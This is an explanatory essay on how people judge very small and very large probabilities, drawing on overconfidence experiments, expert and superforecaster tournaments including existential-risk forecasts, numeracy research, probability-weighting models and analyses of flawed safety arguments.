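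Some critics hoped that people would do better if they judged frequencies instead of single cases. In a study by the psychologist Regina May, students answered 72% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 81%, but estimated afterwards that they had got only 63% right. They were therefore overconfident about single answers but underconfident about the total. To test whether the wording was responsible, Brenner and colleagues gave people the same evidence for both kinds of judgment. They asked 39 students to predict from a short personality profile how other students had answered a questionnaire. Half predicted the answers of one person with that profile and stated how sure they were. The other half estimated what percentage of people with the profile had given each answer. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates, and both were overconfident. Their average estimate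 was 72.1%, but only 59.6% of their predictions were right. Estimates of 100% were too rare to analyse, so the experiment mainly shows that changing the wording does not remove overconfidence in the middle of the scale.

### Experts and forecasters

Forecasts avoid many of these disputes because nobody knows the answers in advance, so nobody can select questions for their surprising answers. Brenner and colleagues list several studies of natural predictions in which people were still overconfident, including physicians who judged whether patients had pneumonia and economists who forecast recessions.

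The best-known record of such forecasts at the extremes comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events that these experts had called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they had called certain did not. Odds of 3:1 would have matched their accuracy on the "certain" events. The experts did about as badly as the quiz participants in 1977, although their questions were not written to trick them. The figures cover forecasts both inside and outside the experts' own specialities. Random errors and the limits of the probability scale may have contributed to these results, but a government that relied on the forecasts would have been wrong just as often,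 whatever the cause.

Rain forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. They make many similar forecasts and learn the next day whether they were right. Yet Silver describes a study of local television forecasts in which it stayed dry about a third of the time after forecasters announced a 100% chance of rain. Television forecasters have reasons to exaggerate, since viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so the number they announce may differ from what they believe.

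The same problem affects warnings of rare and dangerous weather. In *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, Murphy (1991) discusses why forecasters predict such events more often than they occur. Forecasters usually have to say yes or no, so they must judge the chance of a storm and decide whether to warn people in a single answer. If missing a storm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, a forecaster should issue a warning whenever the chance is above about 5%. Most of her warnings may then be false alarms even though her judgment is excellent. Murphy argues that she should state a probability and let users decide how to act, which would remove her reason to exaggerate.

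He also suggests that forecasters make small probabilities easier to use by reporting how the odds compare with the usual odds for that place and season. The chance of a severe storm is rarely high, so even an alarming forecast may look negligible as a percentage. If the usual chance is 0.1% and today's is 2%, the odds have risen from 1:999 to 1:49, or about twentyfold. This comparison helps the public notice the warning, but it doesn't make the forecaster's 2% more accurate.

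Bridge players have a similar advantage to weather forecasters, because they find out within minutes whether a contract succeeds. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players to state the probability that the contract would be made. Experts' probabilities agreed closely with the results, while amateurs were overconfident. The experts' good overall calibration is only weak evidence of their reliability near certainty, which would take thousands of very safe contracts to test.

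A group's average forecast can even be underconfident. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), by Jonathan Baron and other members of the project, explains why moving the group's average forecast closer to 0% or 100% could improve it. One reason is that when an event is almost certain, individual errors can lower a forecast a lot but can hardly raise it, so the average is too low. The other is that each forecaster has only part of the information and is rightly cautious, while the group as a whole knows more. An average of 90% from many well-informed people may therefore justify more than 90% confidence, even if many individuals who say 99% are overconfident.

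The most accurate volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, later took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe how these generalists and a group of specialists debated threats to humanity for four months. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme probabilities for distant events but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they run less risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

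Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached that level.

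One surprise does not prove that superforecasters are badly calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. A surprise also attracts more attention than the unlikely events that never occurred. But the superforecasters underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks too, which suggests they were wrong about the general pace of the field. Such a mistake affects many forecasts at once, so a forecaster can go for years without a surprise and then see several "almost impossible" events happen together.

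## Can people tell one in a thousand from one in a million?

An argument with a thousand independent steps has a 37% chance of being entirely correct if each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. If each step's chance of error is one in a million, the figure rises to 99.9%. In everyday speech, both kinds of step are "practically certain", but someone who treats them alike cannot know whether to trust the argument.

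Telling one in a thousand from one in a million can mean converting the numbers to another format, reacting to them differently, or estimating which one fits a given risk. These are separate abilities, and each needs its own test. A person may know that 1 in 1,000 equals 0.1% and still feel as uneasy about a medicine that harms one patient in a million as about one that harms one in a thousand. Someone who reacts sensibly to both figures in a leaflet may have no idea which is closer to her own chance of dying in a tornado.

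### Converting small numbers

Tests of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers in daily life, include questions such as what percentage of tickets win a car if one ticket in 1,000 does. The answer is 0.1%. Answering 1% makes the chance ten times too large, while working out 1/1,000 = 0.001 and then adding a percent sign makes it a hundred times too small. One in a million is 0.0001%, and each zero dropped or added after the decimal point changes the value by a factor of ten. The "1 in N" format avoids decimals, but a larger N means a smaller chance, which can also confuse people.

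Such slips add errors to extreme probabilities, but they are not the main problem. The people who heard Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's lecture on odds also had a conversion chart, and they still stated odds that were far too large. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute says that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The second number is 6,000 times smaller. This is Karger's impression, not a measurement, but the people he describes could do the conversion and would still have no feeling for the result.

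### Reacting to a stated risk

Researchers can test how people react to a stated probability without requiring them to know anything about the hazard. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told laypeople the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and examined whether they could judge how safe different plants were. People who saw a single very small number barely distinguished between risks that were orders of magnitude apart. The researchers also supplied comparisons with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, and concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell small risks apart.

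People in these experiments saw one number at a time. Someone who reads only "1 in 100,000" and someone who reads only "1 in 10 million" both learn that an accident is very unlikely, and may well give the same answer. Either of them would notice that one risk is a hundred times the other if she saw both figures, so the experiments don't show that people would confuse two numbers printed side by side. But a family living near a plant usually hears about that plant alone, and the judge in a debate decides one leaf question at a time.

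Willingness to pay provides another test. Someone who cares only about expected loss, and would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of a given loss, should pay about $100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of it and $1 to remove a 1 in a million chance. Someone who would pay roughly the same in all three cases has hardly taken the probability into account. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) calls this pattern probability neglect. He cites experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee on money, kisses and electric shocks, in which differences in probability mattered relatively little once the outcome aroused emotions.

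Paying similar amounts to avoid risks of different sizes is not always a mistake. A buyer who suspects that an official figure of "one in a million" is a company's wishful thinking has good reason to ignore it. A buyer may also value removing a risk completely, whatever its size, because she can then stop thinking about it.

Outside the laboratory, too, people's precautions follow recent experience more than probability. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that homeowners buy much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then less and less as their memories fade. They also cite research showing that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they have recently experienced as the worst they need to prepare for. In both cases the long-term danger changes far less than people's willingness to act on it.

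Merely raising a remote possibility can make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, researchers who worked with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) publicly discussed hypothetical risks of contamination. According to Slovic and colleagues, they soon regretted it, because the frightening scenarios attracted the most publicity and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) describe a general pattern in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. An experimenter therefore changes people's estimates of a small probability by asking about it. So does a debater who points to a remote flaw in a step that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

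### Producing the right small number

In the classic study of this ability, published in 1978, Lichtenstein and four colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how common 41 causes of death were in the United States. Some participants learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, roughly one American in 4,000, and then estimated deaths from each of the other 40 causes. Others saw two causes at a time and judged which killed more people and how many times as many. Slovic and colleagues summarise the results.

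Participants usually knew which causes were the most and the least common. But they overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, so their estimates covered a narrower range than the real numbers did. They also made large mistakes about particular causes:

| Comparison | Participants' judgment | Death statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases and accidents | about equal | diseases kill 15 times as many |
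| Strokes and homicides | about equal | strokes kill 11 times as many |
| Diabetes and homicides | homicides kill more | diabetes kills more |

They greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes, from pregnancy and from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning.

The errors in the first two rows are slightly more than one order of magnitude. One in a thousand and one in a million are three orders apart, so people whose errors were no larger than this would still usually rank them correctly. This modest success depended on familiar subjects and, for some participants, a known figure to start from. Someone estimating the chance of a flaw in an unfamiliar argument has neither advantage.

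The errors in people's estimates resembled the imbalances in news coverage. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Among causes with the same actual death toll, those with more coverage also received higher estimates, with correlations of 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warn that this does not prove that newspapers distort people's judgment, because editors may also print what their readers already care about.

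People were often sure of these misjudgments. In the 1977 experiment on causes of death, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50:1 to the false claim that homicides are more common than suicides.

Professionals who need the probability of an event that has never happened often calculate it. For a nuclear reactor, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, and combine the probabilities of the branches. If the diagram lacks a branch, the result can be far too small even when the calculation is flawless. For example, if the known branches add up to 1 in a million and a forgotten one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the true risk is about a hundred times the calculated one.

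Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 that people easily overlook branches missing from a fault tree. They gave students a tree of reasons why a car won't start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. This group should have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems" to account for the missing branches, but it assigned only about twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did hardly better. A judge in a debate may face the same difficulty when deciding whether a list of subclaims is complete.

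### The same people, two very different answers

A survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides evidence that people lack a stable sense of small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. It later gave the same group a list of ten events and their probabilities, including tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming President of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then had to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

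| By 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts compare the 5% with 1 in 30 million, but the second figure comes from the question about AI. Karger gives both pairs as they appear in the table.

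The answers fell by almost six orders of magnitude, while one in a thousand and one in a million are only three apart. Whatever probability the evidence supports, at least one of the two medians for total extinction risk must be off by a factor of more than 800. AI's share of the total risk changed much less, from two-fifths in the first pair of medians to half in the second. The participants seem to have had a view on how the two risks compare, but hardly any on how large either of them was.

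The Institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey cannot show which change mattered. On a percentage scale, 1% may look like the smallest sensible answer, so people who mean "very unlikely" would answer close to it. But a list of rare events encourages small answers in any format. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages (about 0.0003% for lightning) and asking another group for "1 in X" answers after a list of fairly common events.

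One result of a further survey suggests that people's answers depend heavily on the list of events they are shown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the Institute removed the rarest events, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. He isn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, they chose 1 in 15 million because it was at the bottom of the list, and would have chosen a lower number if the list had included one.

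A percentage can serve the same purpose. Karger recalls, paraphrasing, an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI. When the journalist asked whether she put the chance at zero, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%. She apparently chose a number that sounded reassuring to her, but a 15% chance that everyone dies would alarm most people who took it literally.

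Professionals gave percentages similar to the public's, but this is weak evidence that the percentages can be trusted. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, the median expert at 6%, and the public at 5%. The public then gave 1 in 15 million in a second format, which the Institute had not tried on superforecasters or experts when Karger spoke in 2024. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be important. If changing the format lowered the experts' answers by "only" three orders of magnitude, their 3% for extinction from AI would become 1 in 33,000.

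### Disagreement among forecasters

The tournament's participants also gave extremely different answers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 of their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, expressing them as annual risks and setting aside the zeros. Over the whole period, his figures correspond to a range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. The lowest forecast above zero was about 1 in 100 billion. Superforecasters disagreed almost as much as the other participants, with their highest forecast about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero.

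Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low". He left these answers out of his averages because one common way of combining forecasts, the geometric mean, multiplies them together, so a single zero makes the result zero.

Forecasts can differ widely even when everyone reasons well. A doctor who has seen a patient's scan may put the chance of a tumour at 90% while a colleague who hasn't puts it at 1%, and both may be well calibrated over their careers. The forecasters also came with different knowledge and different ideas about how AI would develop. However, they then spent four months exchanging arguments, which should have reduced the differences in what they knew. Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much, and remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had been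 weighing the evidence methodically. If two people share all their evidence and one says one in a million while the other says 37%, that evidence cannot support both numbers.

How much the groups converged depends on the scale. During the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but only by about a third as a ratio, from 12 to 8. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence.

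The forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions cannot show who is right about existential risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between this accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change, did well on the short-term questions, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. When an unlikely event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 and one who said one in a million receive almost the same score.

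### How finely can good forecasters judge?

Better evidence of skill with small numbers comes from the Good Judgment Project. To test whether precise probabilities contain more information than vague ones, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 764,448 of its geopolitical forecasts to coarser values and checked whether they became less accurate. American intelligence analysts, for example, may use "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%. Replacing a forecast of 6% with the middle of that range, 12.5%, roughly doubles the stated chance. This should do little harm on average if the 6% was just a vague impression, but it makes the forecast worse if such events really happen about 6% of the time.

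Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, summarises an early version of the study in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*. Forecasters at every level of skill lost accuracy, and the best lost the most. The benefit of precision did not depend on numeracy, which is further evidence that converting numbers and estimating probabilities well are different abilities. Friedman told the project that forecasters generally gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. But Friedman and colleagues report that the overall result does not depend on extreme probabilities.

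These findings contradict the view that people cannot distinguish small probabilities at all, but Friedman's example of a "very small" difference is 5% against 2%, where the larger number is only two and a half times the smaller. One in a thousand is a thousand times one in a million, yet that pair is much harder to tell apart in a record of real forecasts. Of 1,000 events with a 5% chance, about 50 will happen, compared with about 20 of 1,000 events with a 2% chance, so a researcher can easily see whether forecasters have separated the two groups. Of 1,000 events with a one-in-a-thousand chance, about one will happen, and there is a 37% chance that none will. If none do, the record will look just like that of 1,000 events with a one-in-a-million chance.

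Like weather forecasters, the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had the advantages of many similar questions and quick feedback. Their results show that practised volunteers can use probabilities of around 2% to 5% well, but leave open whether the same people could accurately judge probabilities a thousand times smaller.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2023 that it would directly study whether people can tell such small probabilities apart. Morris describes two tests for top forecasters. One is whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradict each other, as they would if someone rated extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from any cause. The other is whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities and don't have to wait for a rare event.

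The answer could affect policy. Morris mentions that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a catastrophe with a stated chance of 0.000001% as though it were a thousand times more likely. Stan Pinsent replied in a comment that people probably say 0.001% when they mean something smaller much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about chances as low as 0.000001%. If he is right, most stated risks of this size are already too high, and raising them would make them less accurate. The causes-of-death study supports him, since its participants overestimated rare causes. The tournament's public survey gives him less clear support, because nobody knows which of its two answers was closer to the truth.

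In September 2024, Karger reported early results from a large experiment, led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. Some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people and Karger did not know whether the result would hold. He demonstrated the idea by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal allergies to stings were probably more common than that and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct value is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was quite close. The comparison helped because she already knew something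 about allergies and lightning, and could work out which was likely to kill more people.

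## Why do judgments go wrong at the ends of the scale?

People can state a wrong probability because they misjudged the evidence, or because they judged it well and then chose the wrong number for their belief. A better response format may help someone who chose the wrong number, but not someone who is certain of something false.

### Inferences that feel like memories

In their 1977 experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked whether three quarters of the world's cacao comes from Africa or South America. Someone who remembers that the cacao tree is native to South America may conclude that most cacao grows there, but most grows in West Africa. The potato question misleads people in a similar way, because anyone who has heard of the Irish famine may infer that potatoes originated in Ireland.

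In both cases the person remembers a true fact but infers the wrong answer from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, following a suggestion by the psychologist Gordon Pitz, proposed that people overlook such inferences, treating an answer they have inferred as though they remembered it and forgetting how uncertain the early steps were.

Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose a woman chooses between two answers by reasoning in three steps, each with a 90% chance of being right (the figures are invented). All three steps will be right about 73% of the time. If she still picks the correct answer half the time when a step is wrong, she will be right on about 86% of such questions. If she forgets the doubts and says "100%" every time, she will be wrong about as often as untrained people in the 1980 quiz who claimed certainty. Other figures would give other results, so this match is not evidence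 for the explanation, but the example shows that ordinary doubts are large enough to produce errors of this size.

If the explanation is right, people should be more overconfident about answers they have worked out than about those they really remember. They should repeat their mistakes when asked again, which they would not do if the mistakes were random slips. They should also become less sure when they have to think about what they don't know.

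In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested whether thinking about missing information reduces confidence. They first asked 134 students to give reasons for their confidence in three quiz answers, and later to rate from 1 to 7 how much each reason concerned something unknown. For each additional point, students were about three percentage points less confident on average, but no less accurate. This could be because people who already feel unsure mention more unknowns.

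The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 254 people and eight questions, each with four possible answers. Before stating their confidence, some participants had to write down two pieces of information they were missing, such as what kind of car a particular model is. They were overconfident by 15.5 points, compared with 23.5 points for people who weren't asked to do this. Just over half of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy, which may have been luck.

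In another experiment, Walters and colleagues drew questions at random from a large database, so a choice of tricky questions cannot explain the results. Participants answered ten questions normally and then ten more after listing unknowns for each. Their average overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. It fell from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in food, but barely changed on topics where they were not, such as the populations of American states. This suggests that the exercise did more than make everyone cautious, although the difference between the two groups of topics could still be due to chance.

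These experiments support the idea that people neglect what they don't know, but average confidence in them was below 70%, so they don't show how many errors at 99% or 100% have this cause. The exercise works only for unknowns that a person can recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she knows that such weapons require enriched uranium but hasn't considered whether Iraq has any, a prompt may remind her to do so. She won't think to list uranium if she has never learned that it matters.

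### Compression on the log-odds scale

When people see a frequency or a probability and have to report it, they usually overestimate small values and underestimate large ones. Zhang and Maloney (2012) describe this with a straight line on the log-odds scale. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* uses the same formula for reports of confidence:

Lo(π(p)) = γ Lo(p) + (1 − γ) Lo(p₀)

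Here p is the true probability, π(p) is the probability the person reports, and Lo(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope γ (gamma) determines how far apart the reports are. They are correct when γ is 1, too close together when it is below 1 (compression), and too far apart when it is above 1. At the crossover point p₀, the reported probability equals the true one whatever the slope.

When the crossover point is 50%, the last term is zero and the formula raises the odds to the power γ. The table shows the results for a slope of 0.6, a plausible degree of compression, and for a slope of 1.5. Slopes vary widely between tasks and people.

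| True probability | Report with slope 0.6 | Report with slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10% | 21% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% | 96.4% |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.997% |

With a slope of 0.6, the estimate for a one-in-a-million probability is about 250 times too large, and the estimate for a one-in-a-thousand probability is about 16 times too large. The estimates are still in the right order, but the thousandfold difference has shrunk to about sixtyfold. People's estimates of how many die from different causes were compressed in the same way.

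Other tasks produce the same pattern in most people but not all. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people judged relative frequencies in a series of displays. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. In *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) examined a task where people followed a probability that changed over time, and their estimates were right on average across the whole range.

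Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes the distortion to the brain registering probabilities imprecisely and combining them with prior expectations. If so, the usual pattern of errors implies that people register values near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in the middle. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, from Hang Zhang's laboratory, proposes that the mind represents probabilities on a log-odds scale of limited length. Such a scale would make tiny probabilities harder to tell apart than Zhang and Maloney's line does. Their line brings one in a thousand and one in a million closer together but keeps them in order, while a scale that ended at one in a thousand would make them identical.

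Compression should make people too cautious near certainty. With a slope of 0.6, people who said 99.9% would be wrong only about once in 100,000 answers. But in the 1977 experiment on causes of death, people who gave the equivalent odds of 1,000:1 were wrong on 19% of those answers. From odds of 10:1 upwards, accuracy in that experiment rose so slowly with the stated odds that the slope would have to be more than 7. This figure overstates the bias, because random errors also raise it when researchers group answers by stated odds, but compression alone would have made people too cautious rather than overconfident.

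Both errors can occur because they arise at different stages. In most studies of compression, participants receive a probability or see a frequency and only have to report it. In a quiz, they must first work out from their own knowledge how likely they are to be right. Someone who should be 80% sure but feels 99.99% sure will still say 99.6% if compression multiplies her log-odds by 0.6. If she has overlooked every doubt, she starts at 100%, where the log-odds are infinite, so compression leaves her answer at 100%.

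Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) also found that people give more extreme probabilities for events they consider knowable in principle than for events they consider random. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* suggests that because a factual claim is either true or false, people ask themselves how sure they are, and a modest advantage for one side can make them feel very sure. For a random event, they look for a propensity somewhere between 0 and 1. This difference helps explain why people overuse certainty in quizzes, which concern facts, and give small chances too much weight in lotteries, which are random. The leaf questions in a debate mostly concern facts.

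Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*, offer another way to reconcile the two errors. They argue that people sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". Judgments would then depend mainly on the category and hardly at all on the size of the number, which would explain why people ignore a remote danger until someone raises it and then give it too much weight.

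### Round numbers and the meaning of "100%"

People also lose information when they round. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari studied answers to the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that asks older people for the percent chance of future events. The answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10, but about half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. Many people therefore seem to care more about the difference between 1% and 5% than about the difference between 41% and 45%.

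Even a careful respondent can't say "one in a thousand" in whole percentages. She has to choose between 1%, which is ten times too high, and 0%, which means impossible. At the other end, "100%" covers every belief above 97.5% if she rounds to the nearest 5, and above 95% if she rounds to the nearest 10. If she uses only 0%, 50% and 100%, it covers everything above 75%. An answer of 50% is also ambiguous, since it can mean an even chance or "I don't know". Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, warns against taking such grossly rounded answers at face value.

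Rounding could account for nearly all the errors of the probability experts in the 1980 quiz, but only very crude rounding would bring the untrained participants close to their 15% error rate. If their beliefs were spread evenly between 75% and 100% and they wrote "100%" for all of them, they would be wrong 12.5% of the time. Rounding cannot explain the errors at very large odds, because rounding to the nearest power of ten changes odds by a factor of about three at most.

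Words are even less precise than round numbers. According to Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, "certain" is appropriate for probabilities of around 90% to 100%. Someone who is right 95% of the time when she says she is certain is therefore using the word in its normal sense, and a listener who records her answer as 100% is misinterpreting it.

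"100%" can also mean "I see no particular reason for doubt". Someone who uses it this way has looked for an objection and found none, and may never have considered how often she is wrong when that happens. The reliability of her "100%" then depends on how well she finds objections. The betting experiments of 1977 cannot rule this out, because a person who sees no reason for doubt will accept a bet at 50:1. If this reading is right, her confidence will fall as soon as somebody mentions a specific objection, even a weak one.

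### When the reasoning itself is wrong

Even a person without any of these biases can make a mistake in her reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what this means for scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader needs is

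P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound. Suppose that the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and the total is just over one in a million. The report's calculation contributes almost nothing to this total, so making its one in a billion even smaller would hardly change the risk.

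A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk of catastrophe from a flaw is the chance of the flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given the flaw, P(X | ¬A). The second number is usually harder to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If the safety argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁷. Evidence that could support such a number is hard to imagine.

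To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues separate three kinds of mistake:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.
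- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

No one knows the overall rate of such mistakes. One statistical study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Retractions are an imperfect measure of error, because many flawed papers are never retracted and some retractions result from fraud. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though such errors can be fatal. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

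Long arguments have more places for errors. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, calculated a risk below two in a billion per year that the collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The analysis needed around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

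The argument that the accelerator was safe did have a flaw. It relied partly on natural particle collisions never having destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the machine had been running for five years. They corrected the analysis and estimated the risk from accelerators at below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

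Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake could just as easily make a reported risk too high as too low when the probability is moderate, but that a reported risk of one in a billion can hardly fall any further and has plenty of room to rise. Allowing for possible mistakes therefore raises very small probabilities and lowers those near one.

They also argue that tiny probabilities can be useful. Lottery operators can rely on chances below one in a million because the mechanism is simple and has been tested over many draws. Independent arguments also help. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that share a theory do not give this protection.

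Ord and colleagues apply the reasoning to their own paper, which could also be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the reported probability of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

The same limit applies to everyday claims of near-certainty. If a judge misreads one claim in a thousand, and half of those misreadings lead her to the wrong verdict, she can't be more than 99.95% reliable, however strong the evidence is. So her error rate should stop falling at some point even as her stated confidence keeps rising. The 1977 results look somewhat like this, but people made far more errors at the largest odds than careless reading alone is likely to cause.

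### Should anyone ever say 0% or 100%?

Statisticians who follow Cromwell's rule keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for claims that are logically false or logically true, and give everything else a number in between. If every argument might be flawed, perhaps people should avoid 0% and 100% entirely, but logical truths are the main difficulty with doing so. A tossed coin is certain to either land heads or not, and it cannot do both at once. Without 0 and 1, the probabilities of all the possible results could not add up to 1, and a claim could not have a probability of 1 given that it is true.

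The rule is hard to apply because people have to recognise which claims are logically true. The claim that 53 is prime follows from arithmetic alone, so its probability can be 1. But 91 also looks prime, and it is 7 times 13. Someone who says "100%" for every number that looks prime to her will sometimes be wrong, even though each of her claims is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The probabilities she reports have to allow for her mistakes, unlike a probability derived from arithmetic. Under a logarithmic score, she should say about 99.9% even for 53, since a single mistake at 100% would lose her infinitely many points.

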